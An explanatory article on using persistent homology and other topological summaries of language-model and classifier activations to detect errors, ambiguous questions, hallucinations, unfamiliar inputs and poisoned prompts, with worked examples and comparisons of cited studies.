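# Topological probes of neural network hidden states: what they reveal about uncertainty and behaviour

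## What are hidden states, probes and persistent homology?

A topological probe predicts something about a neural network from the shape of the network's internal activity. At every stage of its computation, a network produces long lists of numbers, and each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes are connected, including how many separate pieces they have and whether they contain holes. A topological probe summarises the points in those terms, then uses the summary to predict, for example, whether the network's answer is wrong. Such probes are part of a wider effort to study neural networks with topology. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) surveys four areas of this research and reports the most work on internal representations and activations.

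A network's output can be a poor guide to its reliability. A language model, for example, may write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers use topological probes to test whether the shape of a network's internal activity can show that it is unsure, or behaving unusually, when its output does not.

A simpler kind of probe can detect information that a model's answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest were each a single edit away from a valid one. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a simple classifier using the model's internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on logical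 structures absent from the classifier's training data.

Most of this apparent hidden knowledge was available in the model's output scores. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. The gap between the YES and NO logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones at 0.887. The YES logit was always higher, but by more when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81% without access to the model's internals. "The output" can therefore mean the printed words or the logits behind them, and beating only the printed words is a modest result for an internal probe.

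*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes of a model's hidden states with methods that read its output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and the output methods scored 0.44 to 0.64. On three more ordinary question sets, one model's stated probability that its answer was true did about as well as a score computed from its hidden states. The probes' advantage was large where the model confidently repeated a misconception and small or absent elsewhere.

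### Hidden states, attention maps and linear probes

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned offsets and passes each result through a fixed function. The resulting list of numbers is that layer's hidden state, or activation.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then computes a separate hidden state for each token at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A 20-token question therefore produces 20 hidden states per layer, or 660 in total including the input layer.

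Most language models are transformers, in which tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes an attention map, a table of weights showing how much each token draws on each other token. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) represents a layer's maps as an array of heads × tokens × tokens, so each head has a 20 × 20 table for the 20-token question. Hidden states and attention maps can both be inputs to a topological probe, once the researcher has chosen what counts as a point.

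An ordinary linear probe needs no such decision. It takes a hidden state **a** and computes a weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b)

Here z is the hidden state after standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's training-set average and divides by its standard deviation. The weights w and the offset b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights do not change. Geometrically, training searches for one direction in the space of hidden states along which the two classes separate.

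Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes of this form on multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong intermediate result planted in the text. At the best layer, the probe detected the planted error with a score above 0.98 in all five model variants. At the input layer, the last token's hidden state gave a score of exactly 0.500, so the signal must have come from computation in the later layers. But the same probe was close to chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

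A probe can fail for more than one reason. Villuri and colleagues also gave models a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model must check its final position. On long paths, their probe scored 0.58 and the logit gap scored 0.54. Most likely, the model had not worked out the answer and there was nothing for a probe to find, though a linear probe can also miss information stored in a more complicated form.

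Probes also need to be compared with simpler signals of error. Solutions are more often wrong when they are long, written with low confidence, or responding to hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states add to these signals. Early in the reasoning, they add little to predictions across different questions once the baseline includes question difficulty. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

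A topological probe replaces the hidden state with a few numbers that describe how a whole set of points is arranged, which discards a lot of information. Rotating every hidden state in the same way, for example, would not change the distances between them or any topological feature computed from those distances. A linear probe trained before the rotation would break, because the direction it learned would no longer match the rotated states. The two kinds of probe can therefore respond to different properties of the same activations, and the useful information may not lie in the arrangement.

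Papers in this area often report two measures of success, AUROC and macro-F1. AUROC, used for the scores above, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Macro-F1 is calculated from a classifier's final decisions. It is the average, with each class weighted equally, of the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's cases that the classifier finds).

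AUROC and macro-F1 can differ widely for the same model. One model that always answered YES had an AUROC of 0.887 when its answers were ranked by logit gap. Its decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.333, because their F1 was 0.667 on the valid class and zero on the invalid class.

### Three things called uncertainty

In papers on hidden states, "uncertainty" may mean that an answer is likely wrong, an input is unfamiliar or a question is ambiguous. These cases overlap, but a detector for one can be a bad detector for another.

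Early work on image classifiers distinguished wrong answers from out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats detecting them as two related problems and uses the same score for both, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. That score tends to be lower on misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs than on correctly classified ones.

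*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that out-of-distribution detection "fundamentally deviates from the stated purpose" of catching classification failures. The objection seems right, because a classifier may correctly label an unusual photograph of a dog and mislabel a typical one. An out-of-distribution detector would then flag the correct label and miss the error.

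Ambiguity is different again, because the problem is in the question. If someone asks when "the king" abdicated without saying which king, a model may know every relevant date and still be unable to give the right one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how ambiguity affects existing uncertainty estimates. Its dataset has 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing the context needed to answer. The experiments cover sixteen scoring methods and five language models.

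Every method did worse on average when ambiguous questions were added to the clear ones. The best method on the clear questions fell from 0.644 to 0.427, on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting them in the ideal order. This happened because the models rarely asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it confidently and consistently, so uncertainty scores based on probability or on agreement between repeated answers were low.

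Questions with several acceptable answers caused the opposite error. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N good answers, each gets 1/N, and a score based on the negative logarithm of that probability rises to log N, even though any of those answers would be correct.

The technical literature often divides uncertainty into two kinds, epistemic (the model lacks knowledge) and aleatoric (the data are inherently unclear). For language models, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) links epistemic uncertainty to prompts outside the training distribution. The division is less clear than it seems. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner who has narrowed a yes-or-no prediction down to two hypotheses, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no.

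This learner has as much epistemic uncertainty as possible if the term means disagreement between plausible hypotheses, but almost none if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. A third definition uses distance from the training data, and the example doesn't include enough information to apply it. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which are supposedly separate, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They treat underspecified questions as a separate kind of uncertainty. When judging a probe, it is more useful to ask whether its designers trained it to predict errors, unfamiliar sources or ambiguous questions.

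### From a point cloud to a barcode

Persistent homology is the usual tool for extracting topological features from a point cloud, which is a finite set of points with a distance between every pair. A point cloud has no interesting topology on its own because its points are isolated. One could join points that lie close together, but that requires a cutoff for how close they must be. Persistent homology avoids choosing a single cutoff by trying every distance in turn.

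The Vietoris–Rips filtration is a family of shapes built from a set of points as a distance threshold t grows from zero. At each t, an edge joins every two points within distance t of each other. A larger group is filled in exactly when every pair in it is within t, so three points become a solid triangle and four a solid tetrahedron. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) writes this condition for a group x₀, …, x_k as d(x_i, x_j) ≤ t for all i and j. Nothing disappears as t rises, so each shape contains all the earlier ones.

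The relevant features are connected components (H0), which are the separate pieces of the shape, and loops (H1), which are closed circuits of edges whose interior the triangles have not yet filled. A feature's birth is the threshold at which it appears, and its death is the threshold at which a component merges into another or a loop is filled in. Its lifetime is death minus birth.

The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 illustrate the whole procedure. Four pairs of corners are 1 apart, and the two diagonal pairs are √2 (about 1.414) apart.

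| Threshold t | What joins the shape | Components | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | four corners | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | two diagonals and all the triangles | 1 | 0 |

At the start, each of the four corners is a separate component. At t = 1 the sides appear and join the corners into one component, giving three H0 deaths at 1. The remaining component never dies, and most researchers leave its infinite bar out of their calculations. The sides also form a loop, born at 1. It dies at 1.414, when the diagonals appear and divide the square into triangles that fill immediately.

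The barcode is the list of births and deaths. For the square, it has three H0 bars from 0 to 1, one infinite H0 bar, and one H1 bar from 1 to 1.414. The persistence diagram plots each bar as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. Points for short bars lie near the diagonal.

The loop's lifetime is 0.414. Dividing this by the diameter of the cloud, the largest distance between any two points, gives 0.293. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use such ratios in *TIPS*, a study of ambiguous and otherwise ill-posed questions, to describe loops relative to the size of the cloud. They note as a limitation that shrinking a square uniformly does not change the ratio. A square with sides one hundredth as long would still have a ratio of 0.293, while the loop's raw lifetime would fall to 0.00414. Losing the scale matters if the overall spread of the hidden states carries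 information about the property in question.

Conventions for the scale differ, so numbers from different papers may not be directly comparable. Some authors grow a ball around each point and use its radius as the scale, so that two points join when their balls touch. On that scale, the square's loop lasts from 0.5 to 0.707.

Researchers often call long bars features and short bars noise. This makes sense when recovering an object's shape from a scattered sample, because a hole that survives over a wide range of thresholds is more likely to be real. But a probe can also use short bars if they differ systematically between right and wrong answers, whatever they mean geometrically.

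### Components and the minimum spanning tree

The finite H0 deaths in the barcode are exactly the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length.

Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way of building the tree, shows why. It sorts all possible edges from shortest to longest and considers each in turn. It adds an edge to the tree if the edge joins two separate pieces, and discards it if both ends already lie in the same piece, since adding it would create a circuit.

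The rising threshold meets the edges in the same order as Kruskal's algorithm. When an edge joins two separate components, the algorithm keeps it and one component dies, at a threshold equal to the edge's length. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the edge and no component dies. For n distinct points, the n − 1 edges kept therefore correspond one-to-one with the H0 deaths. In the square, the algorithm keeps three sides and discards the fourth side and both diagonals. It could keep any three sides because they are tied, but the list of lengths is always 1, 1, 1.

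Some topological features are simpler than their names suggest. For example, the mean finite H0 lifetime, one of the seven features that Jiang and colleagues use, is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, so it can be computed without homology. A probe that relies on it measures how far apart neighbouring groups of points are.

H1 contains information that H0 lacks. Four points on a straight line, one unit apart, have the same spanning-tree edge lengths as the square (1, 1 and 1), so their finite H0 bars are identical. But the line never forms an open loop, because the first edges that could close one appear at t = 2, together with the triangles that fill it, so only the square's H1 bar distinguishes the two arrangements.

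### Persistence entropy

A classifier usually needs a fixed number of inputs, while barcodes vary in length. Researchers therefore reduce them to summaries such as the mean or the longest lifetime. Persistence entropy is another, and it measures how evenly the total lifetime is spread over the bars. For n finite bars with lifetimes ℓ₁, …, ℓ_n, Atienza, Gonzalez-Diaz and Rucco (2017), in *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes*, define it as

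E = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = ℓ_i / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_n).

Each p_i is one bar's share of the total. The entropy lies between 0 and log n, and it reaches log n when all the bars have equal length.

The square's three finite H0 bars each have a share of 1/3, so their entropy is log 3, or 1.099 with natural logarithms. Its single H1 bar has a share of 1, so the H1 entropy is 0. Pooling all four finite bars gives three shares of 0.293 and one of 0.121, for an entropy of 1.335, which is 96% of log 4, the maximum for four bars. A paper has to specify which bars it includes, since the entropy of the same four points depends on that choice.

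Jiang and colleagues calculate entropy separately for H0 and H1 and divide it by the logarithm of the number of bars, so the maximum is 1. The square's H0 entropy reaches this maximum. They set the value to 0 when there are fewer than two bars, because the formula would divide by zero. With or without this division, entropy does not depend on scale, so three bars of length 100 give the same result as three bars of length 1.

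### How much a small error can change the barcode

Hidden states vary slightly with numerical precision and small changes to the input, so it would be worrying if a tiny shift could rewrite the barcode. Chazal and colleagues give a guarantee against this. Suppose two clouds X and Y have corresponding points, and that no pairwise distance differs by more than δ between them. Then one can match the bars of one cloud to the bars of the other so that no birth or death shifts by more than δ. Bars of lifetime up to 2δ may appear or vanish, since moving each end by δ is enough to shrink them to nothing. In symbols:

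d_B(D(X), D(Y)) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y) ≤ δ.

D is the persistence diagram, and the bottleneck distance d_B is the largest shift of any point under the best possible matching between two diagrams. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance d_GH is half the largest change in any pairwise distance under the best pairing of the two sets of points. The left-hand inequality is the theorem itself, and it also holds for clouds with different numbers of points.

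Stretching the square into a rectangle of 1 by 1.1 illustrates the guarantee. Two sides grow by 0.1 and the diagonals by 0.072, so δ = 0.1. The H0 deaths move from 1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1.1. The loop's birth is now at 1.1 and its death at 1.487, and neither has moved by more than 0.1. The square's loop is certain to survive any distortion with δ below 0.207, half its lifetime.

Not every summary is fully stable in this way. Atienza and colleagues prove that the change in persistence entropy can be kept as small as one likes by making the change in the cloud small enough, but how small depends on the number of bars and their total length. Jiang and colleagues note that normalised entropy, which is persistence entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of bars, can jump. For example, two loops of equal lifetime have a normalised entropy of 1. Adding a third with a lifetime close to zero lowers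 the value to about 0.63, because the divisor changes from log 2 to log 3.

The bound also depends on the pair of points whose distance changes most. If one token's hidden state moves a long way, δ is large even when no others move, and almost any change in the barcode is then within the bound.

Biased data can mislead a probe even when every barcode is accurate and perfectly stable. Suppose that most of the wrong answers in a test set come from long questions. A question with n distinct token states has n − 1 finite H0 bars, so a probe given the number of bars may predict errors very well just by measuring length. Researchers have to prevent this through their choice of examples. Goel and colleagues compared clean and corrupted versions of the same arithmetic problem, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The two versions still differed in the digits of the planted number, so the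 researchers also tested their linear probe on a type of error missing from its training data.

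## How are a network's activations turned into topological features?

Building a topological probe involves five choices: the objects that serve as points, the distance between them, the filtration, the numbers that summarise the barcode, and the classifier that makes predictions from them. Jiang and colleagues, for example, use the hidden states of one question's tokens at one layer as points. They measure Euclidean (straight-line) distances, build a Vietoris–Rips filtration, reduce the barcode to seven numbers and train a classifier to recognise ill-posed questions. Other researchers choose differently at every step, so two topological probes may have little in common.

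### What the points are

The choice of points determines what a barcode can describe. The table lists the main options, including graphs, where weighted edges replace distances.

| Points or vertices | Distances or edges | What one barcode describes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of one prompt | Distances between hidden states | That prompt at one layer |
| Attention heads, for one response | Distances between attention maps | That response over several layers |
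| Final tokens of many prompts | Distances between hidden states | A sample of prompts at one layer |
| Neurons, for one prompt | Distances between pairs of values from two layers | How that prompt's hidden state changes between the two layers |
| Neurons in adjacent layers, for one input | Strengths of the connections | How that input activates those connections |
| Tokens of one response | Attention weights at each layer | How attention changes across layers for that response |
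| Final tokens of many prompts, at every layer | Nearest neighbours at each layer | How a sample of prompts rearranges across layers |

The most direct option is to treat the hidden states of the tokens as a cloud of points. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the distances are in such a cloud, without computing barcodes. It uses only the prompt's tokens, so the length and correctness of the generated answer cannot affect the result.

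Attention maps can also serve as points. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* takes the maps from a model's last 15 layers and flattens each head's map into a vector. For a 20-token response, each vector has 400 coordinates, and a model with 32 heads per layer would give 480 points. Two points are close when their heads distribute attention similarly.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) study attacks on language models by representing each prompt as one point, the hidden state of its final token. That state can contain information from every earlier token, so researchers often use it to represent the whole prompt. A loop in the resulting point cloud is a ring of prompts, whereas a loop in a cloud of token states is a ring of tokens within one prompt.

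In their second analysis, Fay and colleagues treat each neuron, meaning one coordinate of the hidden state, as a point. The neuron's value in one layer gives the point's horizontal position, and its value in another layer gives the vertical. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates therefore becomes 4,096 points in a plane. If no value changed between the layers, every point would lie on the diagonal and there would be no loops. As a control, they shuffled the neurons' indices, which breaks the pairing between layers. The difference they had seen between normal and attacked prompts disappeared, so it depended on which values belonged to the same neuron.

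*Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike et al., 2021) uses the network's weights as well as its activations. It builds a graph between each pair of adjacent layers, with an edge from every neuron i in the first layer to every neuron j in the second. Each edge has strength |W(i,j) · x(i)|, where W(i,j) is the weight of the connection and x(i) is the value of neuron i for a given input, so the edge strengths change with the input.

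If two neurons with values 2 and 1 feed two neurons in the next layer, there are four edges between them. The first neuron has outgoing weights of 0.5 and −1, and the second has weights of 3 and 0.2. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weights and ignoring the signs gives edge strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 0.2. Lacombe and colleagues compute a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the neurons with the largest possible total strength. Here it contains the edges with strengths 3, 2 and 1. These three strengths form the barcode. As a threshold falls from the strongest edge to the weakest, two components merge at each of them.

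*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) builds graphs from attention to detect hallucinations. At each layer, it averages the attention maps of all heads and keeps the strongest 10% of the weights as edges between tokens. The paper acknowledges that averaging may hide a signal that appears in only one head.

### One prompt or a population

Researchers can score a prompt using a barcode computed from its tokens, but a barcode computed from thousands of prompts describes only how those prompts are arranged relative to each other.

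Fay and colleagues' classifier, for example, takes a summary of 4,096 prompts and classifies them as all clean or all poisoned (containing a planted instruction). It classified every test sample correctly, but it can't detect an attack in a single email. Adding one email to a cloud of 4,096 distinct prompts would add one H0 bar to the existing 4,095 and barely change their average length. The linear classifiers used for comparison label individual prompts, which is a harder task, so the two sets of accuracies aren't directly comparable. Fay and colleagues mainly aim to describe how attacks change the geometry, and a population is a reasonable unit for that.

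Population studies also have fewer independent observations than barcodes. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows a model through training and takes 64 overlapping samples of 160 prompts from a set of 250. Two samples drawn at random would share about 102 prompts on average.

Fay and colleagues take 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts each, or 262,144 draws, from a dataset of about 62,000 examples. Many prompts must therefore appear in several samples. They split the barcode summaries, not the prompts, into training and test sets, so the same prompt can contribute to both. This makes the test easier than one with entirely new prompts.

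*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the overlap by dividing 8,000 prompts into 16 sets of 500. The barcodes still describe populations of prompts, but the variation between sets gives a fairer estimate of how much the results depend on the choice of prompts.

### Sample size and sequence length

The number of points affects a barcode even when the underlying shape stays the same. For example, the four corners of a unit square give three finite H0 bars of length 1. Adding the midpoint of each side gives seven finite bars of length 0.5 instead, which halves the mean lifetime.

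Researchers should therefore compare clouds of the same size. In a small test of attacks designed to evade detection, Fay and colleagues report 64 H0 bars for the clean prompts and 50 for the attacks, so the clouds had different numbers of distinct points. The number of loops fell from 12 for the clean prompts to 4 for the attacks, but some of that drop may come from the smaller cloud.

Larger samples also give more consistent summaries. Fay and colleagues varied the sample size at layer 16 of Mistral 7B, an open language model. As samples grew, summaries from the same class became more alike and those from different classes moved further apart, with little further change between 1,000 and 1,500 prompts.

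With a single prompt, the researcher cannot choose the number of points. Dividing the total lifetime by the number of bars removes the most obvious effect of prompt length, but extra points can also shorten the bars, as in the square.

The effect can be much larger for attention graphs. In a connected graph with no filled triangles, the number of independent loops is the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus one. A 100-token text has 4,950 token pairs, so keeping a tenth of them leaves 495 edges and at least 396 loops. A 1,000-token text has 49,950 edges and at least 48,951 loops under the same rule. A text ten times as long therefore has over a hundred times as many loops, whether or not it contains a hallucination.

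### Distance and dimension reduction

Most of these point-cloud studies use Euclidean distance, which depends on both the direction and the length of the hidden states. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores length, so the choice of distance can change which points merge first.

Of the three points (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the first and third are closest by Euclidean distance, at 1.414, and the second joins them at 9. By cosine distance, the first and second are at distance 0 because they point in the same direction, and the third joins them at 1. Cosine distance ignores the length of a hidden state, so it discards any information about errors that length carries, but with Euclidean distance, differences in length may dominate the barcode even if they mostly reflect something irrelevant.

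Euclidean scales can also differ greatly between layers. Hidden states often grow longer in later layers, and stretching a cloud stretches every bar by the same factor. In Llama 3 8B, Fay and colleagues found that loops appeared later in the filtration for poisoned prompts than for clean ones, by an average of 0.0005 at layer 1 and 18.3 at layer 32. These gaps can't be compared directly as measures of change in shape, because they also depend on scale. The ratio of a loop's birth to its death, which Fay and colleagues include among their features, is unaffected by stretching.

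Some researchers also reduce the number of dimensions before computing distances, as Jiang and colleagues do with their token states. An orthogonal projection, which works like a shadow cast straight onto a wall, can shorten distances but never lengthen them. H0 bars can therefore only shrink or stay the same, but loops can appear or disappear. Projecting the square onto one of its sides leaves two pairs of coinciding points and no loop. A coiled spring has no loop, but projecting it along its length produces a ring.

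For a single short prompt, a large reduction in dimension can be harmless. Twenty points span at most 19 dimensions, even if each has 4,096 coordinates, so projecting them onto those 19 dimensions preserves every distance exactly. A projection fitted to many prompts at once may change the distances.

### Filtrations and nearest neighbours

A filtration specifies the order in which connections appear. A Vietoris–Rips filtration starts with the shortest connections, whereas Lacombe and colleagues start with the strongest ones in their graphs. In both cases, the barcode records how the topology changes over a range of thresholds.

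Gardinazzi and colleagues use a different rule because they want to compare layers. At each layer, they connect every prompt to its k nearest neighbours and fill in every fully connected group. Multiplying all the hidden states in a layer by ten doesn't change this graph, so uniform growth in their length has no effect.

The rule also discards differences in distance, because an isolated prompt still gets k connections however far away its neighbours are. Gardinazzi and colleagues found that the graph was usually connected when k was about 6 or more, so H0 contained no useful information. They chose k = 4 because it gave the most holes. As a check, they removed the shortest edges until each graph had roughly 500 components, and the persistence of loops followed a similar pattern across layers.

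### Following a loop across layers with zigzag persistence

Ordinary persistent homology requires each shape in a sequence to contain the previous one. Successive layers don't meet this requirement because prompts that are neighbours in one layer may be far apart in the next. Zigzag persistence handles sequences in which connections can disappear as well as appear.

Gardinazzi and colleagues insert an extra stage between each pair of layers that contains only the connections and filled groups both layers share. A feature survives from one layer to the next if it is also present in this stage.

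Suppose four prompts A, B, C and D form a square in layer 1, a rectangle of 1 by 1.1 in layer 2, and a straight line with equal gaps in layer 3. Connecting each prompt to its two nearest neighbours gives the following sequence.

| Stage | Connections | Open loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: square | AB, BC, CD, DA | 1 |
| Shared by layers 1 and 2 | AB, BC, CD, DA | 1 |
| Layer 2: rectangle | AB, BC, CD, DA | 1 |
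| Shared by layers 2 and 3 | AB, BC, CD | 0 |
| Layer 3: line | AB, BC, CD, AC, BD | 0 |

The loop appears in layer 1 and persists in layer 2, since the two layers share all four connections. It disappears between layers 2 and 3 because A and D are no longer neighbours. In layer 3, the new connections AC and BD create two triangles, but both fill immediately and leave no hole. The zigzag barcode therefore has one H1 bar, which covers layers 1 and 2. The bar's length measures how many layers the loop persists for, while the length of a bar in a Vietoris–Rips barcode measures a range of distances.

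Counting the loops in each layer separately can miss a rearrangement of the prompts. Suppose that layer 2 instead connected the prompts in the order A, C, B, D and back to A. The first two layers would each have one loop, but they would share only the connections BC and DA, which do not form a loop. The first bar would therefore end and a new one would begin.

Gardinazzi and colleagues demonstrate the method on 12 prompts that ask Mistral which month comes four months after a given one. Each prompt contributes one point per layer. A prominent loop lasts from layer 5 to layer 14 when the points are the hidden states of the month names, and a loop lasts from layer 21 to layer 32 when they are the hidden states of the last word before the answer. They later used the same construction on larger sets of prompts in Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4 (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026, *Zigzag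 Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*).

Samaga and colleagues instead connect the attention graphs of consecutive layers through their union, which contains every edge that appears in either graph. A loop survives if it is equivalent, within the union, to a loop in the next layer. Gardinazzi and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the intersection and union versions encode the same homological information.

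The points used still determine what a barcode describes. Gardinazzi and colleagues' zigzag barcode describes a set of prompts, while Samaga and colleagues' describes a single response and can be used to score it.

### From barcodes to predictions

Fay and colleagues reduce each barcode to 41 summary statistics. They start with five quantities: the deaths of H0 bars, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of H1 bars. For each one they compute the mean, minimum, first quartile, median, third quartile, maximum and standard deviation, which gives 35 numbers. The other six are the total lifetime, the number of bars and the persistence entropy, computed separately for H0 and H1.

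*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* also uses a 41-number summary and credits Fay and colleagues for the type of features. But its summary has 19 numbers from H0, 21 from H1 and the ratio of H1 bars to H0 bars, whereas Fay and colleagues' has 10 from H0 and 31 from H1, so results from the two are not interchangeable.

Many of the 41 numbers carry overlapping information. For Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues discarded features whose correlation with another retained feature exceeded 0.5, which left between four and nine features, depending on the layer.

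A persistence image keeps more detail about where the bars lie. It replaces each point in the persistence diagram with a small smooth bump, divides the diagram into a grid, and adds up the bumps in each cell. Samaga and colleagues use a 32 × 32 grid, which gives 1,024 numbers. They also test persistence entropy, a single number, and the Betti curve, which counts the features present at 32 stages of the sequence.

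Entropy doesn't capture when features appear. If two loops both last from layer 3 to 10, their entropy is the same as if one lasted from layer 3 to 10 and the other from layer 20 to 27. A persistence image distinguishes these two cases, and in Samaga and colleagues' tests, hallucination detection generally worked better with images than with entropy.

Images were also less sensitive than entropy to how the researchers built the graphs. When Samaga and colleagues varied the share of attention weights they kept from 5% to 30%, the AUROC stayed between 0.715 and 0.735 for images but ranged from 0.670 to 0.754 for entropy. Entropy's AUROC was lowest at 10%, the setting they chose for their main experiments.

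Some methods compare barcodes directly. Lacombe and colleagues sort the edge strengths in each spanning tree and compare the largest with the largest, then the second largest with the second largest, down the list. They can do this because the trees for a given pair of layers always have the same number of edges. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one persistence diagram must move to match those of another.

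The last step is to make a prediction. Fay and colleagues use logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe but takes barcode statistics as its inputs. Samaga and colleagues use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both methods need labelled examples of the behaviour they detect. Lacombe and colleagues instead measure how far an input's sorted strengths are from the average for training inputs with the same predicted class. Their score needs no examples of errors or unfamiliar inputs, but it can only show that an activation pattern is unusual.

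### Computing cost

The computation needed for a Vietoris–Rips barcode rises steeply with the number of points. A 20-token prompt has 190 pairs of points and 1,140 possible triangles, while a sample of 4,096 prompts has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triangles.

Fay and colleagues report that computing each barcode from 4,096 points took an average of 36.8 seconds and 2.1 GB of graphics memory. They computed 128 barcodes per layer for five layers in each of six models, or 3,840 in total. This took about five hours on four Nvidia A100 processors, running eight barcodes at a time. These figures exclude running the language model to obtain its hidden states.

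Nearest-neighbour graphs have far fewer connections, so they work on larger point clouds. Gardinazzi and colleagues connected each prompt to its ten nearest neighbours and followed 10,000 prompts across a model's layers in about two hours on a server processor.

Spanning trees are even faster to compute, because the time required is almost proportional to the number of edges. Two layers of 64 neurons have 4,096 connections between them, and a spanning tree includes 127 of them.

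Samaga and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the amount of computation it needs on long texts. In the worst case, the running time of the general zigzag algorithm they use grows faster than the square of the number of vertices and edges. They note that a nearly linear-time algorithm exists for graphs, but they did not use it.

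## Can activation topology show that a classifier's prediction is unreliable?

Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns the logits into probabilities adding up to 1. The highest probability serves as the network's confidence, and it can be close to 1 even for an input unlike anything in the training data. Lacombe and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with a small network that separates two crescents of points in a plane. Its confidence fell only in a thin band between the crescents and stayed near 1 far from both. They proposed a score called Topological Uncertainty, which uses the connections between layers instead of the final output alone.

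Topological Uncertainty measures how much a network's activations on an input differ from its activations on the training data. It combines two earlier methods. Activation graphs came from research on adversarial inputs, and layer-by-layer spanning trees came from neural persistence, a measure of a network's weights that does not depend on the input.

### How Topological Uncertainty works

The score uses the maximum spanning trees described earlier, with edge strengths |W(i,j) · x(i)|. It compares an input's sorted strengths with the average sorted strengths of the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

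For a new input, let w₁ ≥ … ≥ w_N be the sorted strengths of the N tree edges at layer ℓ, and let m₁ ≥ … ≥ m_N be the average list for the class the network predicts. Then

Dist_ℓ(x) = √[ (1/N) Σ (w_i − m_i)² ]

TU(x) = (1/L) Σ Dist_ℓ(x),

where the second sum runs over the L layers in use. A high score means that the input activates the network unusually for its predicted class.

Suppose two neurons with values x = (2, 1) feed two neurons in the next layer through the weights W = [[1, 2], [3, 1]], where each row holds one neuron's outgoing weights. The first neuron's edges have strengths 2 and 4, and the second's have 3 and 1. The tree keeps the edges with strengths 4, 3 and 2, which connect all four neurons, and leaves out the edge with strength 1. If the average list for the predicted class is 3.5, 3, 1.5, the differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the distance is √(0.5/3) = 0.41.

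Doubling both values gives tree strengths of 8, 6 and 4 and raises the distance to 3.44. The tree's edges and their relative strengths stay the same, so the whole increase comes from the size of the activations. Growing the values can raise the distance without limit, while shrinking them to zero can raise it to 2.80 at most.

Sorting the strengths also discards information about which neurons were active. With W = [[1, 2], [2, 1]], the values (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give tree strengths of 4, 2 and 2. But the next layer receives (4, 5) from the first and (5, 4) from the second, and if those were the final logits, the network would predict different classes. The two inputs can get different scores only if the average lists for those classes differ.

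### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Lacombe and colleagues first tested Topological Uncertainty on MUTAG and COX2, two small datasets of molecules represented as graphs. They trained a network with one hidden layer on each dataset, then tested it on molecules from the other and on 100 random graphs with similar numbers of vertices and edges. The score separated familiar from unfamiliar graphs with an AUC of 99.8 to 100. (AUC, also called AUROC, is usually given as a percentage in this literature, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing.) The only baseline, softmax confidence, scored between 1.1 and 31.

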